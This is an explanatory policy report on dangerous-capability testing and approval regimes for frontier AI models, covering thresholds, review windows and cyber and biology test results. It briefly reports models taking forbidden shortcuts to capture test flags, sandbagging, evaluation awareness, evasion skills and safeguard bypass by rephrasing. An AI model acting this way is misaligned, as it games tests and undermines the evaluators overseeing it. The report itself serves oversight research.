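# Testing New AI Models for Dangerous Capabilities: What an Approval Evaluation Must Cover and How Long It Takes

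## What an approval evaluation is

An approval evaluation is a set of tests whose result decides, or helps to decide, whether a developer may release an AI model or put it to use. The United States already regulates aircraft and medicines this way. An aircraft maker may not sell a new type of plane until the Federal Aviation Administration has verified the ground and flight tests, and a drug company may not market a medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the trial results. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to adapt the aviation procedure to AI, uses the term "approval regulation" for any scheme in which a firm needs a regulator's explicit approval, based on experiments on the product itself. The review window is the period during which the evaluator has the model and the developer holds back some specified use of it, usually public release.

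### Frontier models and dangerous capabilities

The proposals single out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, define them as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They wrote "could" because many of their proposed rules would have to apply before anyone knows whether a model has such abilities. A law therefore needs a substitute measure that officials can check early. Laws draw the boundary differently, but the usual measure is the amount of computation used in training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that 10^26 arithmetic operations had become the standard threshold for extra scrutiny. He conceded that capability would be a more direct measure if it could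 be known in time.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to very large harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer can produce a model with such an ability without intending to, because companies train for general competence and the skill that lets a model repair a program also lets it break into one. Developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, so the proposals put much more weight on testing the model than on inspecting its design.

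### From training to release

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than a hundred independent experts helped to write, describes how a model is developed and released. The developer first collects and cleans the data, then pre-trains the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. These run for weeks or months, adjusting the weights as the model processes billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen material, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and alternates between training and testing until the model meets the specification. Engineers then build the model into a system by adding software such as a chat window, web access and filters. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. Finally, the developer deploys the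 system to customers or inside the company, and continues to update it.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment, so evaluators can start testing before training ends. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists three possible starting points: checkpoints during training, the finished model before deployment, and the deployed model. Shevlane and colleagues would start before the training run begins, by testing weaker models to try to forecast what the larger one will do.

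Early testing gives evaluators more time, but a model can become considerably more capable between a mid-training checkpoint and release, and recent models gain more in that period than earlier ones did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and extra computation during use, and less from model size. Finding no dangerous capabilities in an early checkpoint is therefore probably weaker evidence of safety now than it would have been in 2023. Testing only the final version also has a drawback. Shevlane and colleagues point out that testing a safety-trained version may reveal little about the base model underneath, which matters if a thief or a customer can undo the safety training.

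Evaluators have reason to keep testing a model after release, because researchers may later find ways to make it more capable. Researchers had known about GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for many months before some of them showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly better. But if the developer publishes a model's weights, the pre-release test is the last one that can make much difference, because nobody can recall the model and users can remove its protections more easily.

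A rule about "release" can also overlook internal use, meaning the developer's own use of a model before or without public release, including for AI research. Anderljung and colleagues observe that companies often use new models in house well before launch, that some models may never go on general sale, and that a model can be stolen before release. Shevlane and colleagues suggest testing even a coding assistant meant for the company's own AI researchers, in case it can insert subtle vulnerabilities into their code. A review window therefore has to specify which use it delays. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that sets up a voluntary review, specifies release to "other trusted partners". The order does not stop the developer's own staff from using the model in the meantime.

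### Ability, tendency and safeguards

An evaluator testing a model that writes very good code might ask whether it can break into a bank's network, whether it would try this unprompted during a harmless job, and whether a criminal could get it to do so despite the company's safeguards. These questions need different tests, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which examine what it tends to do. A capability test starts from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a particular actor could use a model, or a model could act, to cause a particular harm. The evaluator tests how far the model gets on the steps that people find hard, or runs an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. The evaluator then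 compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or a refusal. The results mean little without good elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools, extra training and computing effort to bring out the most a model can do.

Tendencies are harder to test. A model's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down shows very little about what it would do if it could actually prevent a shutdown. Shevlane and colleagues expected comprehensive alignment tests to be the hardest to build, because evaluators want assurance about behaviour across a wide range of situations and cannot foresee them all.

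Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as refusals, misuse filters, monitoring and access limits. Shevlane and colleagues classed a model's resistance to malicious users as part of alignment. It seems better to treat it separately, because many safeguards sit outside the model and can fail while the model itself stays the same. To test safeguards, an evaluator plays the attacker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attacks have become more difficult, but users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards can also hide how capable a model is, and they describe testing a version that does not refuse, with its filters off. A thorough evaluator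 therefore needs at least two versions of the same model, one without these safeguards and one with the safeguards meant for public use.

If a model plainly lacks the ability to cause a given harm, the other questions hardly matter for that harm. If it has the ability, Shevlane and colleagues would treat it as highly dangerous by default, and would want very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of good behaviour before anyone deployed it. It is therefore very important to avoid a false clearance, a finding that a model is below a threshold when it is above it. Weak elicitation can produce a false clearance, as can sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability on a test. A model may also behave differently from how it would in real use if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that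 models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

### What hangs on the result

The same test result can stop a launch or be filed away by the company, depending on who has the authority to act on it.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer sees the test results and decides alone what to do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The company wrote these conditions, judges whether it has met them, and may revise them, so this is not an approval evaluation, though it can look much like one from inside the company.

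A law can go further and require disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their capability thresholds, but that clause lets each developer decide where the thresholds lie. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding US state proposals had failed to gain much support, while more modest ones that matched industry practice had become law.

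A test is an approval evaluation only when permission depends on the result. Belfield calls this "release gate regulation". The regulator reviews independent tests and either authorises deployment or sends the developer back for more testing, safeguards or training. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one, and would reserve both for the highest-risk activities.

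Governments could also give an agency the power to block deployment, an intermediate option that is easy to confuse with a licence. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, offered governments a set of options in which developers test their own models, an independent evaluator reviews their risk assessments, and an agency can seek to block deployment if the review finds a serious failing. In one version, the agency would have to go to court to do so. If the review is late, a developer that needs a licence can't release the model until the review is finished, whereas under a power to block, the developer may well release it anyway.

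### How the idea developed

By the spring of 2023 ARC Evals, now called METR, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release, looking for the ability to spread and sustain themselves without human help. That May, Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, developed such tests into a general scheme. They suggested that in a mature regime an outside auditor or a regulator might have to approve a risky training run. According to *Certified Safe*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, supported licensing in testimony to the US Senate that year. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley also published a framework that made licences conditional on testing before deployment, among other things. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed an arrangement among developers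 in which, when a model failed a dangerous-capability evaluation, its developer would pause certain work and other developers would pause related work.

Companies adopted the evaluations and thresholds but not the licence. The first company policy appeared in September 2023. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later.

Meanwhile, governments set up bodies that could test models but had no power to refuse approval. The two most relevant here are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. In September 2024, Belfield listed ten countries and the European Union as members of an international network of such institutes. The American testing programme dates from the Biden administration, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and relies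 on voluntary agreements to examine models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. A security executive quoted by CPO Magazine in June 2026 listed Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies with agreements. The executive thought that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with a striking ability to find software flaws, had hastened the US administration's return to pre-release scrutiny.

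Mythos also changed the argument for binding rules. In 2025, Anthropic had backed disclosure laws because it thought nobody yet understood the dangers well enough to write precise laws against them. In June 2026, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had arrived and that government should be able to block a frontier model as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. Such a rule would bind his own company as well as its rivals.

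### Too short or too long

Shevlane and colleagues thought regulators might set a minimum length for testing before release. Three years later, the American order set a maximum of 30 days. An earlier version had allowed 90 days, according to *New AI Executive Order*, an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block. President Trump pulled a draft in May 2026 partly because of the longer window, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*.

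A longer window is useful mainly because it reduces errors. Charnock and colleagues argue that with more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix the tests that break and run them again. This reduces both false clearances and false alarms, and developers have good reason to want fewer false alarms. But a long review also ties up the developer's staff, can disrupt its release schedule and delays the benefits of the model for everyone who would use it. Some of those people may be working on safety. Anderljung and colleagues worry that heavy regulation would burden research on making AI reliable, and so worsen the problem it was meant to solve.

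AI changes more during a regulator's review than drugs or aircraft do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a 30-day review takes about a seventh of the doubling period and a 90-day review takes more than two fifths. Faster progress would make both fractions larger. A regulator that takes three months to review each model may give careful answers about models that developers are already replacing.

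Extra days also help only if the evaluator can use them well. When OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits relied on methods that did not yet exist. Anthropic concedes that there is no mature body of independent evaluators. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks, and noted that most existing AI standards predate general-purpose models. An evaluator who has no settled test for a model will spend much of the window building one, however long the window is.

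## Deciding which dangers to test for and where to draw the line

Officials have to name the dangers before anyone can build tests for them, and the list has to be short because each danger needs its own specialists and tests. Anthropic's June 2026 framework is limited to risks where the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausibly within reach of frontier models in the near term. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on an OpenAI proposal of the same name, notes that a list confined to catastrophes leaves out privacy violations, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, the harms behind most AI regulation. Khan finds the narrow list defensible, and also convenient for developers. The narrow list suits an approval evaluation because a regulator can more easily correct the other harms after release.

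A fixed list also misses dangers that nobody has thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. A regulator could set aside part of each review for open-ended exploration and use the findings to revise the list.

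### From a feared harm to a threshold

The statement "AI could help someone attack the water supply" is too vague to test. To make it testable, a designer first specifies the actor, including their skills, money and time, because a model that greatly helps a novice may be of no use to an intelligence service. The designer then lists the steps from intention to harm and looks for the one where this actor would probably fail alone but the model could help. Evaluators can't let anyone carry out the real attack, so the designer picks something observable to stand in for that step. Finally, the designer sets the level at which a result triggers action.

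Stelling and colleagues call the stand-in a key risk indicator and pair it with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its set level, the control indicator must reach a matching one. Both levels should follow from a stated risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm that someone is prepared to accept. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining such a tolerance, and their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

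Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook, sets thresholds that are unusually specific about who would be using the model. A model crosses one if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It crosses another, for new weapons, if it lets a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. A model could easily cross the first threshold and fall well short of the second.

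But even these thresholds are not numerical. "Significantly help" could mean many things, and Anthropic concedes that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Many companies haven't even specified who the model might help. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

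### An example: an unskilled group and a utility

Suppose the feared harm is a long outage at a water or power company, and the actor is a small group with a few thousand dollars, a few months and no training in hacking. The table gives the group's chance of success at each step without the model's help, assuming it has completed the earlier steps. The figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

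| Step | Chance without the model |
|---|---|
| Find a utility within reach | 80% |
| Get into its office network | 50% |
| Cross from there to the control systems | 5% |
| Cause a serious outage | 10% |
| Keep the service down for a long time | 50% |

Multiplied together, these give a 0.1% chance that an attempt succeeds. If twenty such groups try every year, one succeeds about every fifty years.

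A model that made the first step certain would raise the overall chance only to 0.125%, while one that raised the chance of completing the third step from 5% to 50% would raise the overall chance to 1%, or one success every five years. The designer should therefore test the third step, the crossing to the control systems. A reasonable test would use a simulated utility network in which the model starts on the office side and tries to reach the controls, guided by someone without training.

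The trigger level depends on how many successful attacks the government will tolerate. If it will accept at most one every ten years, and there are twenty attempts a year, each attempt's chance of success must stay below 0.5%. The other four steps multiply to 2%, so the chance of crossing must stay below 25%. Setting the trigger at exactly 25% would be unwise, because the simulation will differ from a real utility. It may have no alert defenders, which makes the test too easy, but real attackers have months to find better ways of using the model, and the evaluator doesn't. Stelling and colleagues want safety margins in thresholds because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A trigger of 10% might be sensible here.

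If the model also raises the chance of success at the fourth step from 10% to 50%, the same tolerance allows only a 5% chance at the crossing, which the group already had without the model. The right threshold for one step depends on how much the model helps with the others, so the evaluator needs at least one test that runs through several steps in sequence.

Nobody knows the real figures, and the number of groups is probably the least certain. Writing them down still helps people see what they disagree about. Someone who thinks there are 200 such groups should conclude that one already succeeds every five years with no AI involved. No threshold for the model can then bring the rate down to one success every ten years, so the designer has to ask how much the model adds.

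### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is based on how much harm people could do with the model, while a relative threshold is based on how much more harm they could do with it than with the models and tools they already have.

The argument for relative thresholds is that withholding a model deprives lawful users without making anyone safer if attackers can download an equally good one. Anthropic moved some way towards this view in 2026. Its earlier policies committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Its current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk. If an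 argument about relative risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and an oversight trust must approve the risk report.

A relative threshold can let risk build up because the baseline moves. Suppose each new model raises the group's chance of success by a fifth, and evaluators compare each model only with the one before. After ten models the chance is about six times what it was, even though every model passed. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

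Anthropic's argument is also much weaker for a regulator than for a company. Anthropic can't bind its rivals, but a regulator can hold every developer in its market to the same threshold. A regulator can't do much about foreign models or weights that are already public, but it can fix the baseline at a date. Anthropic does this in its threshold for new weapons, which uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Small increases then add up instead of disappearing. Officials can still consider what is freely available, but it seems better to do so when they decide how to respond to a model that has crossed the threshold.

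### The bare model and the deployed system

The designer must also specify whether the threshold applies to the bare model, without its safeguards, or to the system that customers will use. Clearance based only on the deployed system is no more reliable than the safeguards. But if clearance depends only on the bare model, good safeguards don't count, and a model that is very useful for defending networks might never pass.

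The two can work in sequence. If the bare model scores above the threshold, the developer must show that its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's policy works this way. Once a model can help people with basic training make existing kinds of weapon, the developer should argue convincingly that small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using its products or by stealing the weights. If the developer plans to publish the weights, only the bare-model result matters much.

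A bare model in this sense should still have its tools. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier system can do depends on context, prompting, the tools connected to it and the other systems it works with. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) argues that the important capabilities increasingly come from groups of AI agents that share memory, call tools and pass work to one another. Present laws attach duties to individual models, but De Mooy would extend the review to the whole group, including which tools and data the agents can reach and how one failure leads to others.

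In the utility example, a model that can't cross to the control systems alone might manage it as one of several agents with good scanning software. The evaluator should therefore test the model with its safeguards off and its tools available. No evaluator could test every system that customers will build, since most won't exist at the time of release, but it could instead test a few demanding setups chosen in advance.

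### What current designs cover

Three American documents from June 2026 differ on all of these choices.

| | Dangers | Models covered | What the review judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House order | Cyber capability only | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Capability |
| Anthropic framework | Biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, automated research and development | More than 10^25 training operations, from a developer with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Risk of the model as deployed, allowing for safeguards |
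| OpenAI blueprint | Cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; misalignment; self-improvement | "The most capable" models, with no figure | Capabilities, safeguards and the resulting risk |

The order, Executive Order 14409, is the narrowest. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". It has no equivalent for biology, loss of control or automated research, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at designing viruses but mediocre at hacking. CAISI's separate voluntary agreements do include biological and chemical risks.

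OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) has the longest list of dangers to test for, but it applies to the evaluations that companies would run themselves. For the government's evaluation, OpenAI specifies only "frontier capabilities", the effectiveness of safeguards and the risk profile of the deployed system. A legislator who adopted that wording would still have to specify which capabilities to test for.

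Anthropic's fourth category also needs a tighter definition. The framework refers to automated research "in key domains" that could accelerate the other three risks, and the company's policy gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as examples. The summary published with Amodei's essay mentions only AI research. Testing for one field is a much smaller job than testing for four, and Anthropic tests only for AI research at present. Legislators can't borrow a cyber threshold from Anthropic either, because the company wants the law to cover cyber attacks but doesn't include them in its policy's table of thresholds.

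The documents also differ on what brings a model under review. Under the order, a model is covered if it has the dangerous capability, so somebody has to test it to find out. Developers can ask the government about a model still in development. They may not be able to tell for themselves, because the threshold is secret and officials share it only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November 2026 the administration declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit. Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is absolute or relative, or which actor the agencies had in mind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026)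 adds the concern that the NSA director both sets and applies the standard, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a cyber test would help attackers and let developers train for it. But De Mooy points to export controls, under which the government published the limits, such as key lengths for encryption, and kept its assessment methods classified. Developers could then predict whether a product needed a licence.

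Anthropic's figures are public and easy to check. De Mooy considers training computation a useful screen but a poor definition of risk. Developers can arrange their training to stay below the line, better algorithms need less computation, and later training that uses little computation can add abilities without crossing it. LawAI, commenting on a draft California report, warned that a threshold nobody updates will eventually cover harmless models, miss dangerous ones, or both. Anthropic accepts that the amount of computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall. It proposes reviewing the criteria every year and perhaps later using a threshold based on capability. The money test would also exempt a small company that cheaply trained a very dangerous model.

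### Dangers without an agreed measure

Khan's main objection to OpenAI's blueprint is that two of its central dangers, loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI), have no accepted measure. Khan thinks a duty to monitor something the field can't yet define can't bind anyone until a measure exists. Several of OpenAI's provisions also depend on "severe risk", which has no definition either. Khan compares the blueprint's "critical safety incident" to a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

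The method in the utility example doesn't fit loss of control well. The model itself is the actor, so the designer can't specify the actor's skills in advance, and much depends on what the model would do in situations unlike the test.

OpenAI wants CAISI, which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls by its new name, CAISSI, to develop benchmarks and indicators of self-improvement as an urgent priority. Developers would share their own measurements, and certified assessors would check them periodically instead of waiting for a release. Khan replies that the firms being measured would be helping to design the measures.

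Anthropic's policy already sets a rough threshold for automated research. The threshold is crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computation and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, and at the doubled rate it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

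That definition is specific enough that someone with access to the company's data could dispute whether Anthropic had met it. It is less useful for approving a particular model, because it concerns the whole company's rate of progress, and an evaluator can't observe a year's progress during a short review. The word "expects" avoids the delay by allowing a forecast instead. It is also hard to separate the effect of automation from that of more staff and chips. OpenAI's periodic assessments suit this danger better than a test at release.

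Anthropic bases its threshold for loss of control more on circumstances than on a score. The threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. An inspector can check the first two conditions by looking at how the company uses the model. Once all three hold, the developer should make a strong argument that the system won't carry out sabotage that leads towards a catastrophe. At first, that argument may rest mostly on what the model can't do. Anthropic acknowledges as a weakness that an argument one party finds good may not satisfy another.

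Khan's objection would also leave the list of dangers empty if every duty required an agreed method of evaluation, because Khan thinks that even cyber and biological capabilities lack one. It seems more reasonable to base each duty on how well the danger can be measured. Where a decent stand-in exists, as in the utility example, the law can set a level that triggers action. Khan is right that a pass mark for self-improvement would be premature, but the law can require developers to disclose and explain their figures before anyone agrees on what figure is too high.

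### When a modified model needs a new review

Developers keep changing their models after release. If every change needed a 30-day review, a company that updated its model each month would always be under review. But if changes needed no review, a developer could submit a weak version for approval and then improve it.

OpenAI asks for "clear thresholds" for when later versions need re-evaluation but proposes none, and the executive order has no rule for later versions. Anthropic's framework comes closest to providing one. A developer would have to publish a new system card, a document reporting a model's tests and capabilities, in either of two cases. The first is when the model is materially more capable, in any of the four risk categories, than any covered model the developer has deployed before. The second is when its safeguards are materially weaker than those on an earlier model of similar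 or greater capability. The second case is easy to forget because a company can raise the risk without changing the model itself, for example by relaxing its misuse filter.

This rule concerns publication, and it would be flawed as a trigger for approval reviews. It compares a new model with any model already deployed, so a developer could avoid review by releasing a series of small improvements, none of them material compared with the last. Twelve monthly updates of 5% each compound to an improvement of about 80%. Anthropic's policy avoids this by comparing new models with those whose risks the company has publicly analysed, so small improvements accumulate until they require a new analysis. A law should likewise compare each version with the last one that had a full review.

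It should also define "materially" with a number. Neither Anthropic document does, and without one the developer would decide what counts. Learning whether a model has improved requires testing it, so a practical approach is to run a short, fixed set of tests on every version and do a full review only when the gain on some danger exceeds a set margin. For the utility, the short test might cover only the crossing. If the fully cleared version crossed in 2% of attempts and the trigger is 10%, a new version that crosses in 6% should probably go back for the longer test, because it is halfway from the cleared version's rate to the trigger.

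Some changes should lead to a new review regardless of the short tests' results, because they alter who can use the model and for what. Publishing the weights is the clearest case. Others are removing a safeguard that the clearance depended on and connecting the model to powerful tools that the evaluator never tried. De Mooy would have officials watch for such changes in release and reach, as well as for changes from further training. De Mooy would also hold accountable whoever assembles and deploys a system, not only the company that trained the model. Under that rule, a customer who builds a far more capable system from an approved model would need their own review.

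Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models. A developer could then get clearance for a family of models up to a stated level of capability, with stated safeguards, and release new versions within those limits without a separate file for each.

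## Tests for each dangerous capability

Evaluators test for these dangers in five main ways. The quickest is a question set, which a computer can run and mark in a few hours. In an automated task, the model works with software tools until it succeeds or uses up its budget. A simulated environment combines many such tasks, so the model has to plan and recover from its mistakes. In expert probing, specialists question the model and press it on the steps they know to be hard. The fifth is the uplift study, which needs human volunteers. Formats later in this list generally come closer to the real harm but take longer and produce fewer results.

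### Cyber offence

Cyber tests are the most developed because evaluators can run an attack on an isolated computer system and check automatically whether it worked. UK AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window, which tests what a model knows about hacking but not whether it can hack. It then turned to capture-the-flag challenges, in which the evaluator hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a known weakness and gives the model tools to attack it. A program marks the attempt as a success if the model submits the flag.

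Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the hardest of four levels of cyber challenges, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Before April 2025, no model had completed any task at that level. The evaluators gave the model five attempts at each challenge, with up to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

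These challenges are quick to repeat, but each covers only one skill. For example, CAISI and UK AISI used ExploitBench in July 2026 to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench as a measure of whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a working attack. A model could score well on it and still be poor at finding vulnerabilities.

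Models can also get the flag by breaking the rules. UK AISI found that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it checked had done so, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, The Decoder reported. An automated check for the flag alone can't distinguish a legitimate solution from a forbidden shortcut, so a person or another model has to read the records of the runs.

A real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether a model can carry one out, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must work through alone. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting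 completed steps lets evaluators compare models that fail to finish.

Another range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on industrial control systems like those at a power or water company. Mythos Preview failed it at first, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure provided very little evidence about its ability to attack the controls. A newer checkpoint of the same model later finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. An evaluator most interested in one hard step, such as crossing into a utility's control systems, should start some runs right beside that step so that an unrelated obstacle is less likely to hide the model's ability.

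Neither range had defenders, and the evaluators had left a weak route in The Last Ones for the model to find. UK AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no planted route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards off. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the number of completed runs at 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was about $168 per success, so twelve runs cost roughly $2,000, but building the range took five months.

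That is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a reasonably secure small network, though a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, so they effectively started with a foothold. Next time, the institute plans to test starting from outside the network and from inside it separately. Zero Energy also had automated security controls but nobody watching and responding, so the result doesn't show whether the models could stay hidden from a security team.

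Avoiding detection may be a separate skill from finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that each test a single skill. The score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%, while the score for evasion rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. An evaluator who reported only the average of these scores would obscure the result for evasion, the skill that probably matters most against a well-defended bank.

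### Biology and chemistry

Biological tests use knowledge, written plans and harmless laboratory work as stand-ins for making a weapon. Evaluators use question sets first because they are fast. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, some with images. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, scored 43.8%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that models were rapidly passing expert baselines in the fields the institute tests.

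A high score shows that the model has knowledge a novice lacks, but not that a novice could use that knowledge. Novices may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and may lack the manual skill to follow a correct one.

Automated tasks go a little further. The model might plan an experiment or operate design software, and graders mark the result against a list of requirements. In expert probing, a specialist can follow up on vague answers and distinguish workable suggestions from those that only sound plausible. But the findings depend heavily on a few people's judgement, and an expert may steer the model past mistakes that would stop a beginner.

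An uplift study directly measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The evaluator randomly divides volunteers into two groups, gives one group the model, and compares their results. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25% of the available marks, while those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%.

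Laboratory work gave a much less alarming result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together stand in for the skilled work of producing a virus. About four of the roughly 76 novices with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with about five of the roughly 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

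So few people finished in either group that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect on completion, so the models may still have helped. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. On growing cells, for instance, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

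Anthropic's trial and the laboratory trial don't contradict each other, because Anthropic's tested writing a plan and the other tested carrying out the work. The laboratory trial is closer to the threat from a novice working alone, while Anthropic's written exercise may better represent the threat from someone who already has laboratory skills but needs a plan.

The larger difficulty for an approval evaluation is that the laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time its results appeared. Its finding of little uplift therefore can't justify approving a model from late 2026. The trial still helps evaluators interpret faster tests, because it shows that models could beat virologists on written questions while giving beginners only modest help in the laboratory. An evaluator could repeat such a trial every year or two to judge how much practical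 help a given score on written questions implies.

There are fewer public results on chemical weapons than on biological ones. The same test formats work for chemistry, with harmless reactions in place of dangerous ones, but a good biological test does not necessarily cover chemical weapons, even if a law puts both in one category.

### Autonomy and time horizons

A model that needs a person to correct it every few minutes can do only limited damage on its own. Autonomy tests therefore measure how long a task the model can finish without help. Evaluators give it a set of tasks and check the results automatically.

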